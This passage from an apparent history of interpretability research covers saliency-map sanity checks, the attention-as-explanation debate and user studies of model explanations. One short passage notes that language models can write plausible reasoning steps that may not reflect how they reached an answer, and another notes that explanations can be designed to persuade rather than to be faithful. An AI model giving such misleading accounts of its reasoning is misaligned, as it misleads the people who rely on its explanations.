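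He found five such aims in the literature: trust, knowledge of causes, good performance in new conditions, useful information for a decision-maker, and fairness. Even a single aim, such as trust, can mean different things. If trust is only confidence that a model is accurate, good test results are enough and interpretability adds nothing. If it is a willingness to hand over control, people also need to know which cases the model gets wrong, and whether a person would have got them right.

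The asthma problem concerns a model's performance in new conditions, and so does gaming, where people change their behaviour to get a better score. FICO used logistic regression for its credit models partly because it was interpretable, but borrowers could still improve their debt ratio without spending less by asking for higher credit limits. Rudin replied to worries about gaming that a good score rewards real improvement. This example suggests that the reply is weak even for debt.

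Some of the properties that supposedly make a model interpretable concern transparency, or how the model works. Lipton distinguished three kinds:

- **Simulatability:** a person can work through the whole model, from input to prediction, in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each feature, weight and calculation has a meaning that people can grasp.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** researchers understand the training procedure, and can prove, for example, that it always reaches the same solution.

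A model can have one of these properties without the others, so Lipton rejected the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks. Researchers understand how linear models train much better than they understand how neural networks do. But a linear model with thousands of features may be harder to work through than a small network, and linear models often need heavily processed features to match the performance of a network that uses the raw data.

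A single weight can also be easy to read but misleading. Lipton pointed out that the weight for vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on the other features. Suppose there are equal numbers of older and younger people, and 80% of the older people and 20% of the younger ones are vaccinated. Among older people, 10% of the vaccinated and 15% of the unvaccinated get flu. Among younger people, the figures are 2% and 3%. Vaccinated people get flu less often in both age groups, but their overall rate is 8.4%, compared with 5.4% for unvaccinated people, because most of the vaccinated are older. The weight for vaccination is minus three percentage points in a linear model that includes age, and plus three in one that doesn't.

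Lipton put everything else under post hoc explanation, which can be useful without revealing how a model works. He noted that people explain their own decisions this way, because they can't inspect the workings of their own brains. But he warned that developers who design explanations to please users could produce, deliberately or not, "misleading but plausible explanations". He compared this to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" can disguise racial or gender discrimination. He advised anyone who claims interpretability to say which kind they mean, and anyone who offers a post hoc explanation to state its purpose and show that it achieves it.

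Later work with professionals supported the view that "interpretability" refers to several things. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) found in *Gamut* that data scientists interpreted models for different reasons and adapted their explanations to the audience, often having to balance simplicity against completeness.

### When a system needs an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. They did not expect this broad definition to settle much. They found more than 20,000 publications on interpretability from the previous five years, and thought researchers mostly judged it by "you'll know it when you see it".

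Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argued in 2017 that many systems need no explanation, such as software that sorts mail by postal code or helps aircraft avoid collisions. Either mistakes have no serious consequences, or people have studied the problem thoroughly enough to trust the system anyway. They argued that an explanation becomes necessary when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete, which is different from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate by how much. If a medical program aims only to control cholesterol and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment, nothing in its calculations reveals the omission.

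This is close to Lipton's account, and it has the advantage that developers can use it to decide when they can do without explanations. However, developers don't always know that their problem is incomplete. The pneumonia researchers knew about asthma, but had not noticed the similar patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed three levels of testing, which make it easier to see what earlier researchers had and hadn't shown:

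| Level | Who takes part | Task | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts in the subject | Their real work, or part of it | Testing whether LIME and SHAP improved fraud analysts' decisions |
| Human-grounded | Often members of the public | A simplified task | Asking Mechanical Turk workers which object a Grad-CAM heatmap showed |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Measuring a stand-in for quality, such as the size of a model | Counting the tests in TREPAN's trees |

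In a human-grounded experiment, people might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different output. An application-grounded experiment provides the strongest evidence but is also the most expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that researchers compare an AI system's explanations with those of human experts, to see how much any explanation could help.

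Tests without human subjects depend on studies of people. Counting rules, for example, is a sensible way to compare two rule lists only if someone has already shown that people understand shorter lists better. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table, with a row for every real task and a column for every method, that researchers could use to work out what makes tasks similar. Filling in a single cell might require a trial in a hospital, so they proposed starting with guesses about what matters, such as how much time the user has, and checking them in simpler experiments.

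### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

Researchers also disagreed about how "interpretability" and "explainability" were related. Lipton used "interpretable" both for transparent models and for black boxes with post hoc explanations. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, used both "interpretability" and "explainability" to mean how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Rudin reserved "interpretable" for readable models and "explaining" for post hoc accounts of black boxes.

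A paper can call a neural network with a heatmap interpretable in one of Lipton's senses, but not in Rudin's. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that papers with "explainability" in the title were sometimes about interpretability and vice versa, which made the literature hard to follow even for them. They also said review papers had failed to distinguish explaining a black box from designing a readable model. Lipton had made a similar distinction five years earlier, but used "interpretability" for both.

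In 2020 researchers still had not agreed on definitions. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, noted that researchers often used the terms interchangeably, and chose "interpretability" because it was more common in machine learning. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) credits Lipton and Doshi-Velez and Kim with trying to clarify the field's definitions and aims, but focuses on how to do the research well.

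### How people explain things to each other

Miller thought researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, even though philosophers and psychologists had studied the subject for decades. He surveyed more than 250 publications and drew several lessons for AI.

Miller argues that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. He calls the thing that didn't happen the *foil*. He imagines a program that identifies small animals from pictures. If someone asks why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it can answer that the animal has six legs instead of eight. If the foil is a fly, which also has six legs, the program can answer that the animal has two eyes instead of five. Neither answer has to list all the features of a beetle. The program can also infer from the question which part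 of its reasoning the person doesn't understand.

People often leave out the foil, the alternative they expected. If they ask why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if they expected her to leave it closed, but not if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning. Many explanation methods have no foil, which is why Rudin's two nearly identical heatmaps of a husky fail. The counterfactual explanations of Wachter and colleagues do have one, since they explain to an applicant why the lender refused the loan rather than granting it.

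Explanations are also selective. Almost every event has many causes, and people pick one or two, favouring those that are unusual or close to the event. In experiments, people preferred simple explanations even when more complicated ones were more likely. Statistics tend not to satisfy them unless someone also explains what causes the pattern. Finally, explanations are social, because a good one depends on what the other person already knows, as MYCIN's developers had discovered.

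These findings come from everyday explanations between people, and an engineer looking for a fault may want to see every cause. Miller himself mentions philosophers who deny that all "why" questions are contrastive. More seriously, he and Lipton disagreed about persuasion. Miller suggested that when an explanation is meant to build trust, a less likely but more convincing one might sometimes be better if it leads people to act in a positive way. Lipton had warned about such explanations. Miller's suggestion is hard to accept when someone is contesting a decision and needs the true reason, whether or not it is convincing.

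Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) also looked at whether XAI researchers were using any of this work. Their paper, *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*, takes its title from a book by Alan Cooper, who blamed badly designed software on programmers who design it for themselves. Miller and his colleagues believed that AI researchers were likewise designing explanations for themselves. To check, they examined the 17 papers on explainable AI in the reading list for a 2017 workshop on the subject. Eleven cited no research on how people explain things, and only one based its algorithm on such research. Of the 14 papers that had something to evaluate, four reported experiments on people. The sample is small, as they acknowledged, but the workshop's organisers compiled the list from researchers' suggestions, so it probably reflects what the field considered important.

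*On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) still uses Miller's account to study explanations of models that combine images and text.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Researchers in human-computer interaction had been testing explanations on people before this debate began. Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*, showed more than 200 people examples of what a system did, with different kinds of explanation, and then tested their understanding. People understood the system better and trusted it more when they were told why it had acted as it did. Explanations of why it had not done something else were less effective, which does not fit well with Miller's emphasis on contrast. The 21 people interviewed for *Are Explanations Always Important?*, a 2012 study of everyday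 systems, tended to think that looking at an explanation would take more effort than it was worth.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested two common assumptions, that people benefit from a model with few features and that they benefit from seeing how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the same prediction, so only the presentation of the model varied. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people either saw its weights, such as $350,000 for every bathroom, or got a black box.

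In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

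The last apartment was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction, which was much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The later experiments examined why:

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did seeing the weights make people worse at correcting the mistake? |
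|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Actual New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, closer to the US average | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before they saw the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no with it |

In the third experiment, the researchers also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

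weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.3 million and changes their estimate to $1.1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the eight-feature black box.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload kept people who were busy with the weights from noticing the odd combination of rooms. The effect of the warning supports this. People in the first two experiments also still had their guess of the model's prediction on the screen, which may have pulled their estimates upwards. The fourth experiment left out the guessing and still found the effect, so the guess can't be the whole explanation.

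The results count against the expectation that a readable model will automatically help all its users, but less strongly against Caruana's argument that experts should inspect a model before anyone uses it. The researchers could invent the three-bathroom apartment because they had read the weights and seen that the model overvalued bathrooms.

### Data scientists and their charts

Kaur and colleagues, who included Caruana, wanted to know whether professionals do better. They planted several common faults in 1994 US census data and used a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then explored the data and the model. Six used InterpretML, software for additive models like Caruana's, and five used SHAP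 with boosted trees.

Four of the 11 participants noticed the problem with age. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category. On average, they found 2.5 of the six issues but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at age 38, could not think of a reason for it, and decided it made sense because the chart showed it. Others trusted the tools because they were popular.

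Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. Only 5.6% of participants could accurately say what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant. People read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, and with less mental effort. Participants with more experience were more cautious about using the model.

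This is good evidence that people misread these tools, including the charts of a readable model. It doesn't show that the tools did harm overall, because nobody did the same work without a tool.

### When the person and the AI are equally good

Many earlier studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI system in these studies was usually much better than the people. In one study, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone recognised them 87.0% of the time. The apartment study had the same pattern. A team is worth having only if it does better than either the person or the AI alone, and for that people have to notice when the AI is wrong.

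Bansal and colleagues, including Ribeiro, one of LIME's inventors, therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews meant highlighted words.

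The human-AI teams beat both the people and the AI working alone on every task. But teams shown explanations did not do significantly better than teams shown the AI's confidence without explanations. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects almost cancelled out. This conflicts with DARPA's finding that explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues' evidence is stronger on this point because they designed their study to separate the effect of explanations from the benefit of a superior AI.

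In both the apartment study and the team study, seeing a model's reasons did not by itself make people better at spotting its mistakes. The apartment study also shows that one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's simplified tests can mislead, since the people who were best at predicting the model's output did not make better decisions with it. These results are compatible with LIME's husky experiment, in which explanations made students less likely to trust a bad classifier, because those students were judging a whole model from ten predictions with an obvious pattern, which is easier than deciding whether to believe a single answer. Most participants in the apartment and team studies were members of the public with little at stake, so doctors or judges might behave differently.

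Changing how people use a model may help more, as the warning and the early estimates seemed to do in the apartment experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggested hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, but did not test this. Bansal and colleagues tried also explaining the alternative answer when the AI was unsure. This may have made people slightly better at deciding when to agree with the AI, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy.

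## 2017 to 2020: testing whether explanations match the model

The experiments on apartment prices and product reviews measured what people did with explanations, but they could not show whether the explanations accurately described the model. This is hard to test because researchers usually have no known answer to compare an explanation with. They make a heatmap, for example, because they don't already know which pixels a network relied on.

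In 2017 Kindermans and colleagues proposed an early alternative to judging heatmaps by eye. They shifted every input by a constant without changing the network's decision, then checked whether the explanation also stayed the same. Several of them soon helped devise two more demanding tests.

### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a heatmap of what a network has learned should change if someone destroys what it has learned. Their first test works like this:

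1. Make a heatmap of a photograph with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and make the heatmap again.
3. Continue down the network, one block of layers at a time, until no learned weights are left.
4. Compare each new heatmap with the original, both by eye and with measures such as rank correlation.

They also tried randomising one layer at a time and leaving the others alone, with similar results.

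In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network can only guess on new images, so its heatmap for a 0 should look different from that of a network that has learned to read digits.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps for an image of a small bird barely changed as the network's weights were randomized, so they would be useless to an engineer looking for a fault in the network. Guided Grad-CAM had outperformed guided backpropagation when Selvaraju and colleagues tested their maps on people.

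With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative values broke up almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird remained visible, and the rank correlation stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs. The method multiplies the average gradient by the image's difference from the baseline, so the image shows through even when the gradient is random.

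Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The two looked very similar, so a map can be convincing even if it barely depends on what the network learned.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Some of the objections concern the way the researchers compared the maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, note that integrated gradients passes instead of failing if the comparison keeps the signs. They also found a fault in one of the similarity measures, SSIM, which contains the factor

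(2σ<sub>AB</sub> + C) / (σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² + C),

where σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² are the variances of the two maps, σ<sub>AB</sub> is their covariance and C is a small constant. For identical maps the factor is 1. For two maps of unrelated random noise the covariance is zero, so the factor is close to 0, which counts as an excellent result. A method that ignored the network and printed random dots would do very well. Gradients of deep networks tend to look noisy, which may explain part of their good score.

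Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should stay dark on the map. In ResNet, a type of network with shortcuts that carry signals around each layer, randomising a single layer left many of the class scores close to their old values, so there was little reason to expect the explanation to change. In another test, which covered parts of the image with a blurred copy, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did much better than the gradient.

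Several of these researchers invented LRP and had an interest in the outcome, but the argument about noise is mathematical and doesn't depend on who makes it. The argument about lower layers is a weaker defence of guided backpropagation, whose maps changed little even when every layer was random.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a saliency map may well highlight it for a random network and should highlight it for a trained one. They designed tasks in which the maps for the two networks should differ. In one, they paired photographs from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted both objects for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained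 one, so both methods passed the test.

This shows that guided backpropagation doesn't completely ignore the network. But the method still isn't safe for ordinary photographs of one object, where a good map and a useless one can look alike. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but conclude that the test is too weak to choose between methods. Researchers still use it as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new type of image classifier.

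### Removing pixels and retraining

Passing the randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the model, and the map could still highlight the wrong pixels. Bach and colleagues' pixel-flipping test checks for this, but the unnatural images it creates can distort the result, as Sundararajan and colleagues had objected.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a network loses when altered images are unlike its training data. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%, but a new network trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information, and the first network had failed mainly because they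 were unlike its training data.

They therefore proposed "remove and retrain", or ROAR. An explanation method ranks the pixels of every training and test image, the researchers replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and they train new networks from scratch on the result. If the ranking is good, the new networks should do badly. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs and trained five networks for each combination. On ImageNet, the networks trained without the top 90% of pixels had these accuracies:

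| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| VarGrad, applied to the gradient | 10.41% |

Removing the pixels that the three standard methods ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. VarGrad, which makes 15 noisy copies of an image, calculates a map for each and scores every pixel by how much its value varies across the maps, did far better than any standard method. SmoothGrad, which averages the values, was no improvement, but a variant that squares them before averaging also did far better. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain these results, though they noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects.

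The main result slightly understates how well heatmaps work as people use them. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed value, so strongly negative pixels came last. When they squared the values so that only size mattered, the standard methods did slightly better than chance. Simonyan and colleagues had also ignored signs when they drew their maps.

Retraining creates another difficulty, because the retrained network is not the one that produced the explanation. If two parts of a photograph carry the same information, the new network can learn from whichever part is left, even if the original used only the other. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that ROAR measures which features matter to a model's accuracy rather than to a particular prediction. The test also seems to favour smooth maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying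 Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM did slightly better than the method the paper introduces, but that method did as well once the researchers blurred its maps. The results of the same experiment, on a set of small images, matched those of Hooker and colleagues for the weaker methods. With integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed.

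### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers who worked on language seemed to have an easier way to see what a model was using. Many of their networks contained an *attention* mechanism. The network first turns each word *t* of a text into a list of numbers, h<sub>t</sub>. The attention mechanism gives each word a score s<sub>t</sub> and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

α<sub>t</sub> = e<sup>s<sub>t</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup>.

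The prediction then depends on the weighted sum Σ α<sub>t</sub>h<sub>t</sub>. Researchers often shaded the high-weight words in a text and presented them as the reason for the prediction. Because the weights are part of the computation, this explanation looked more trustworthy than one from a separate method.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show how important each word is to a model's prediction. They mainly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information forward. They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. The average rank correlation with the gradient was only 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball. For a simpler network that processed each word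 separately, the correlation on film reviews was about 0.65.

They then changed the attention weights in a trained network and left everything else alone. In one negative review, most of the attention was on the word "waste". They found another set of weights that put most of it on "was", and the network still gave the review a 1% chance of being positive. Shuffling the weights at random usually changed this prediction by less than one percentage point. They found such alternatives for many texts, and argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be the word responsible for the prediction.

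An invented example shows how this can happen. In a recurrent network, the numbers for "was" also contain information about the words around it. If "waste" alone would give the review a score of −4.4 and "was" alone would give −4.0, then putting 90% of the attention on "waste" and 10% on "was" gives a score of −4.36, or a 1.3% chance that the review is positive. Swapping the two weights changes the score to −4.04 and the chance to 1.7%. The prediction hardly changes because the numbers for both words already contain the negative information.

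Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's finding about correlations but not their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought attention could be an explanation without being the only possible one.

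Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention at all. On the two datasets of news and discussion posts, a network that gave every word the same weight did almost as well, so they set those datasets aside. They also retrained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much attention weights vary by chance. The weights varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which made the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those patients less impressive.

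Next they trained an adversary, a second network that had to match the first one's predictions on every text while keeping its attention weights as different as possible from the first one's. This was harder than changing the weights text by text, but it often worked. To test whether the adversary's weights were as good as the originals, they gave both sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. The table shows the simple network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

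| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were much worse, except on anaemia, where they had stayed closer to the originals. Attention weights are therefore not arbitrary. But this test measures whether they pick out words that are useful for the task, and does not show that the original network relied on those words.

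Much of both papers still holds. Jain and Wallace were right that a shaded text can't be taken as the only true account of a prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed at the end of their paper. Wiegreffe and Pinter also showed that the attention weights still contain information about which words matter, though this varies with the data. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) ran experiments on people, using only tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance, and still concluded that attention could not serve as an explanation. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, expected the dispute to continue for some time.

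### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers disagreed partly about what an explanation has to do. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) used existing terms to distinguish two qualities of an explanation: *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, and *plausibility*, how convincing it is to people. They complained that many researchers mixed the two up or didn't say which they were measuring. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. This may be worse than no explanation, because the judge will believe the explanation gives the model's reasons.

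Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model by looking at it, since anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. They imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though every explanation was false. DARPA's evaluation did not rule out this problem. Someone who only wants good decisions might still accept such a system.

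Jacovi and Goldberg applied the same standard to models that are supposedly readable by design. Attention, for example, was considered readable until researchers tested it. Such tests matter less for Rudin's short rule lists, where the reader can carry out the whole computation, than for her image networks, which only show that two patches are similar.

Explanations in ordinary language can most easily be plausible without matching the model. Some systems have a separate component that writes a reason for each decision. It is trained on reasons that people have written, so it learns to sound like a person explaining the decision, but this training doesn't ensure that the reason is true of the model. Language models that write out their reasoning before an answer raise a similar problem. Fluent steps that lead to the right conclusion are plausible, but a reader can't tell from the steps alone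 whether the model used them to reach its answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg also criticised the habit of declaring a method unfaithful because of one counterexample. Like Rudin, they expected every such explanation to misrepresent the model somewhere. They called for measures of *how* faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input, and left their design to others.

### What the papers actually tested

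In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues checked how widely researchers had adopted such tests. They examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. About 58% included a quantitative evaluation, and 22% reported a study with people. Fewer than a quarter of those studies involved experts in the subject, or about 5% of all the papers.

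They also divided the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, including correctness (their term for faithfulness), compactness and coherence, which is close to plausibility. Most papers that measured any of these properties measured only one or two. Coherence was among the most common, and papers often measured it by comparing explanations with what people would expect. A paper could therefore report quantitative results after testing only whether its explanations looked right.

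The figures probably understate the amount of testing on people, because the twelve conferences don't include the main ones on human-computer interaction. Nauta and colleagues also left out appendices. Still, most of the well-known methods appeared at these conferences, and the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence was falling by 2020.

### What attributions cannot do

Later researchers asked whether some of the failures were unavoidable. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studied methods with two properties. First, the contributions add up to the whole change in the prediction, as Shapley values do. Second, if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and many people saw this as a reason to trust them.

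Suppose a model uses only a person's age and predicts a 30% risk for a 50-year-old, when the average predicted risk is 20%. Age must then get a contribution of +10 percentage points, so the explanation is the same whether the predicted risk rises or falls with age around 50. Bilodeau and colleagues proved more generally that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, using such an explanation is not reliably better than random guessing for telling whether raising a feature would raise the prediction, or whether the model responds to small changes in that feature at all.

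This result concerns the worst case and doesn't apply to simple models such as linear ones, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard data sets. People do use attributions this way. In one study of clinical trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question, then running the model on suitably altered inputs, which is how Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals work. The plain gradient is also reliable when the question is only about a tiny change in the input.

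Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a different limit, which applies to rankings of strongly correlated features. For example, a lender's data might include income and the ratio of debt to income. Training the same type of model twice, with different random numbers, can produce two equally accurate models, one that relies more on income and one that relies more on the ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and second for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it declares a tie, which makes it incomplete. A computer has checked the proof. In a survey of 77 public data sets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%.

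Someone checking one of the models should want to see a real difference, as with the unstable explanations of LIME and SHAP. The instability is more troubling for a lender that must tell applicants the main reason it refused them, because that reason could change when the lender retrains its model on the same data. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging SHAP values over 25 or more models and reporting ties. The average is stable, but it describes the whole group of models, and the lender used only one of them to refuse the applicant.

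## 2017 to 2020: studying the inside of the network

Even a faithful heatmap shows only which parts of an image mattered, not what the network detects in them. Some researchers therefore studied a network's units and weights to find out what it had learned.

Researchers had looked inside neural networks before 2017. Bau recalls that the 1986 paper that popularized backpropagation, the usual way of training neural networks, also examined a network that judged whether a row of pixels was symmetrical. Its weights showed that the network had learned a correct method that people could understand. The network was tiny enough to study this way, but image-recognition networks have thousands of units, and researchers needed tools to study them.

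### The image that excites a unit most

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to show what a unit in any layer of a network computes. They could have looked for the training images that gave the unit its highest values, but someone would then have had to work out what those images had in common. Instead, they had a program construct an image. If h(x) is the unit's value for an image *x*, the program looks for

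x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where ‖x‖ is the overall strength of the image (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). Without a fixed strength ρ, the program could often raise the value just by making the same pattern stronger.

For a first-layer unit the answer is simple. If a unit multiplies two pixels by 3 and 4 and ρ is 1, the best image is (0.6, 0.8), which has the same proportions as the weights. For deeper units, the program has to search:

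1. It starts with random pixels.
2. It calculates the gradient of the unit's value with respect to the pixels, keeping the network's weights fixed.
3. It changes the image slightly in that direction and rescales it to the average strength of the training images.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the value hardly rises.

Erhan and colleagues called this *activation maximisation*. The later search for counterfactuals works in much the same way.

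"Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network" (2009) described a way to search for the image that most excites a given unit. The researchers tested it on networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. For some third-layer units the search produced shapes that resembled digits, and for others it produced corners. The researchers were surprised that most of nine random starting points led to roughly the same image. When they fed each unit's best image back into the network, it mostly excited that unit and not the others. But with 20-by-20-pixel patches, the searches no longer led to the same image, and the researchers suspected that the method had worked only because their images were so simple.

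In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made the method work on GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), a network for full-sized photographs. An unrestricted search mostly produced noise, fine patterns that activated the unit strongly but never occur in photographs. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial perturbations. Blurring the image at each step removes the noise but also discourages real edges. Using a second model to make the image resemble a photograph gives the most realistic results, but a viewer can't tell which details came from that model. Olah and his colleagues mainly used lighter restrictions. They shifted, rotated and resized the image slightly before every step, so that a pattern had to activate the unit despite these changes. They also reduced the noise by adjusting the image's frequencies instead of its individual pixels.

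A clear picture of what activated a unit could still mislead. The image that most activated one unit showed eyes and the curved top of a dog's head. When the researchers added a term that rewarded a set of images for differing from one another, some of the new images had no eyes, but they all had the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon similar in texture and colour to dog fur. For another unit, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars.

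The pictures also did not show how the units connected to the network's behaviour. Google acknowledged this when it announced a follow-up article, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018).

### Scoring units against labelled concepts

Somebody has to interpret a picture of a unit, and two people may disagree. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a score. They combined several collections of images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to objects, parts, materials and other concepts, and compared every unit with 1,197 concepts. A unit here means a filter together with its feature map. For each one, their program does the following:

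1. It runs all the images through the network and finds the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image and marks the region above the threshold.
3. It compares the marked regions *M* with the regions *L* that people labelled with a concept, using the "intersection over union" across all the images:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.

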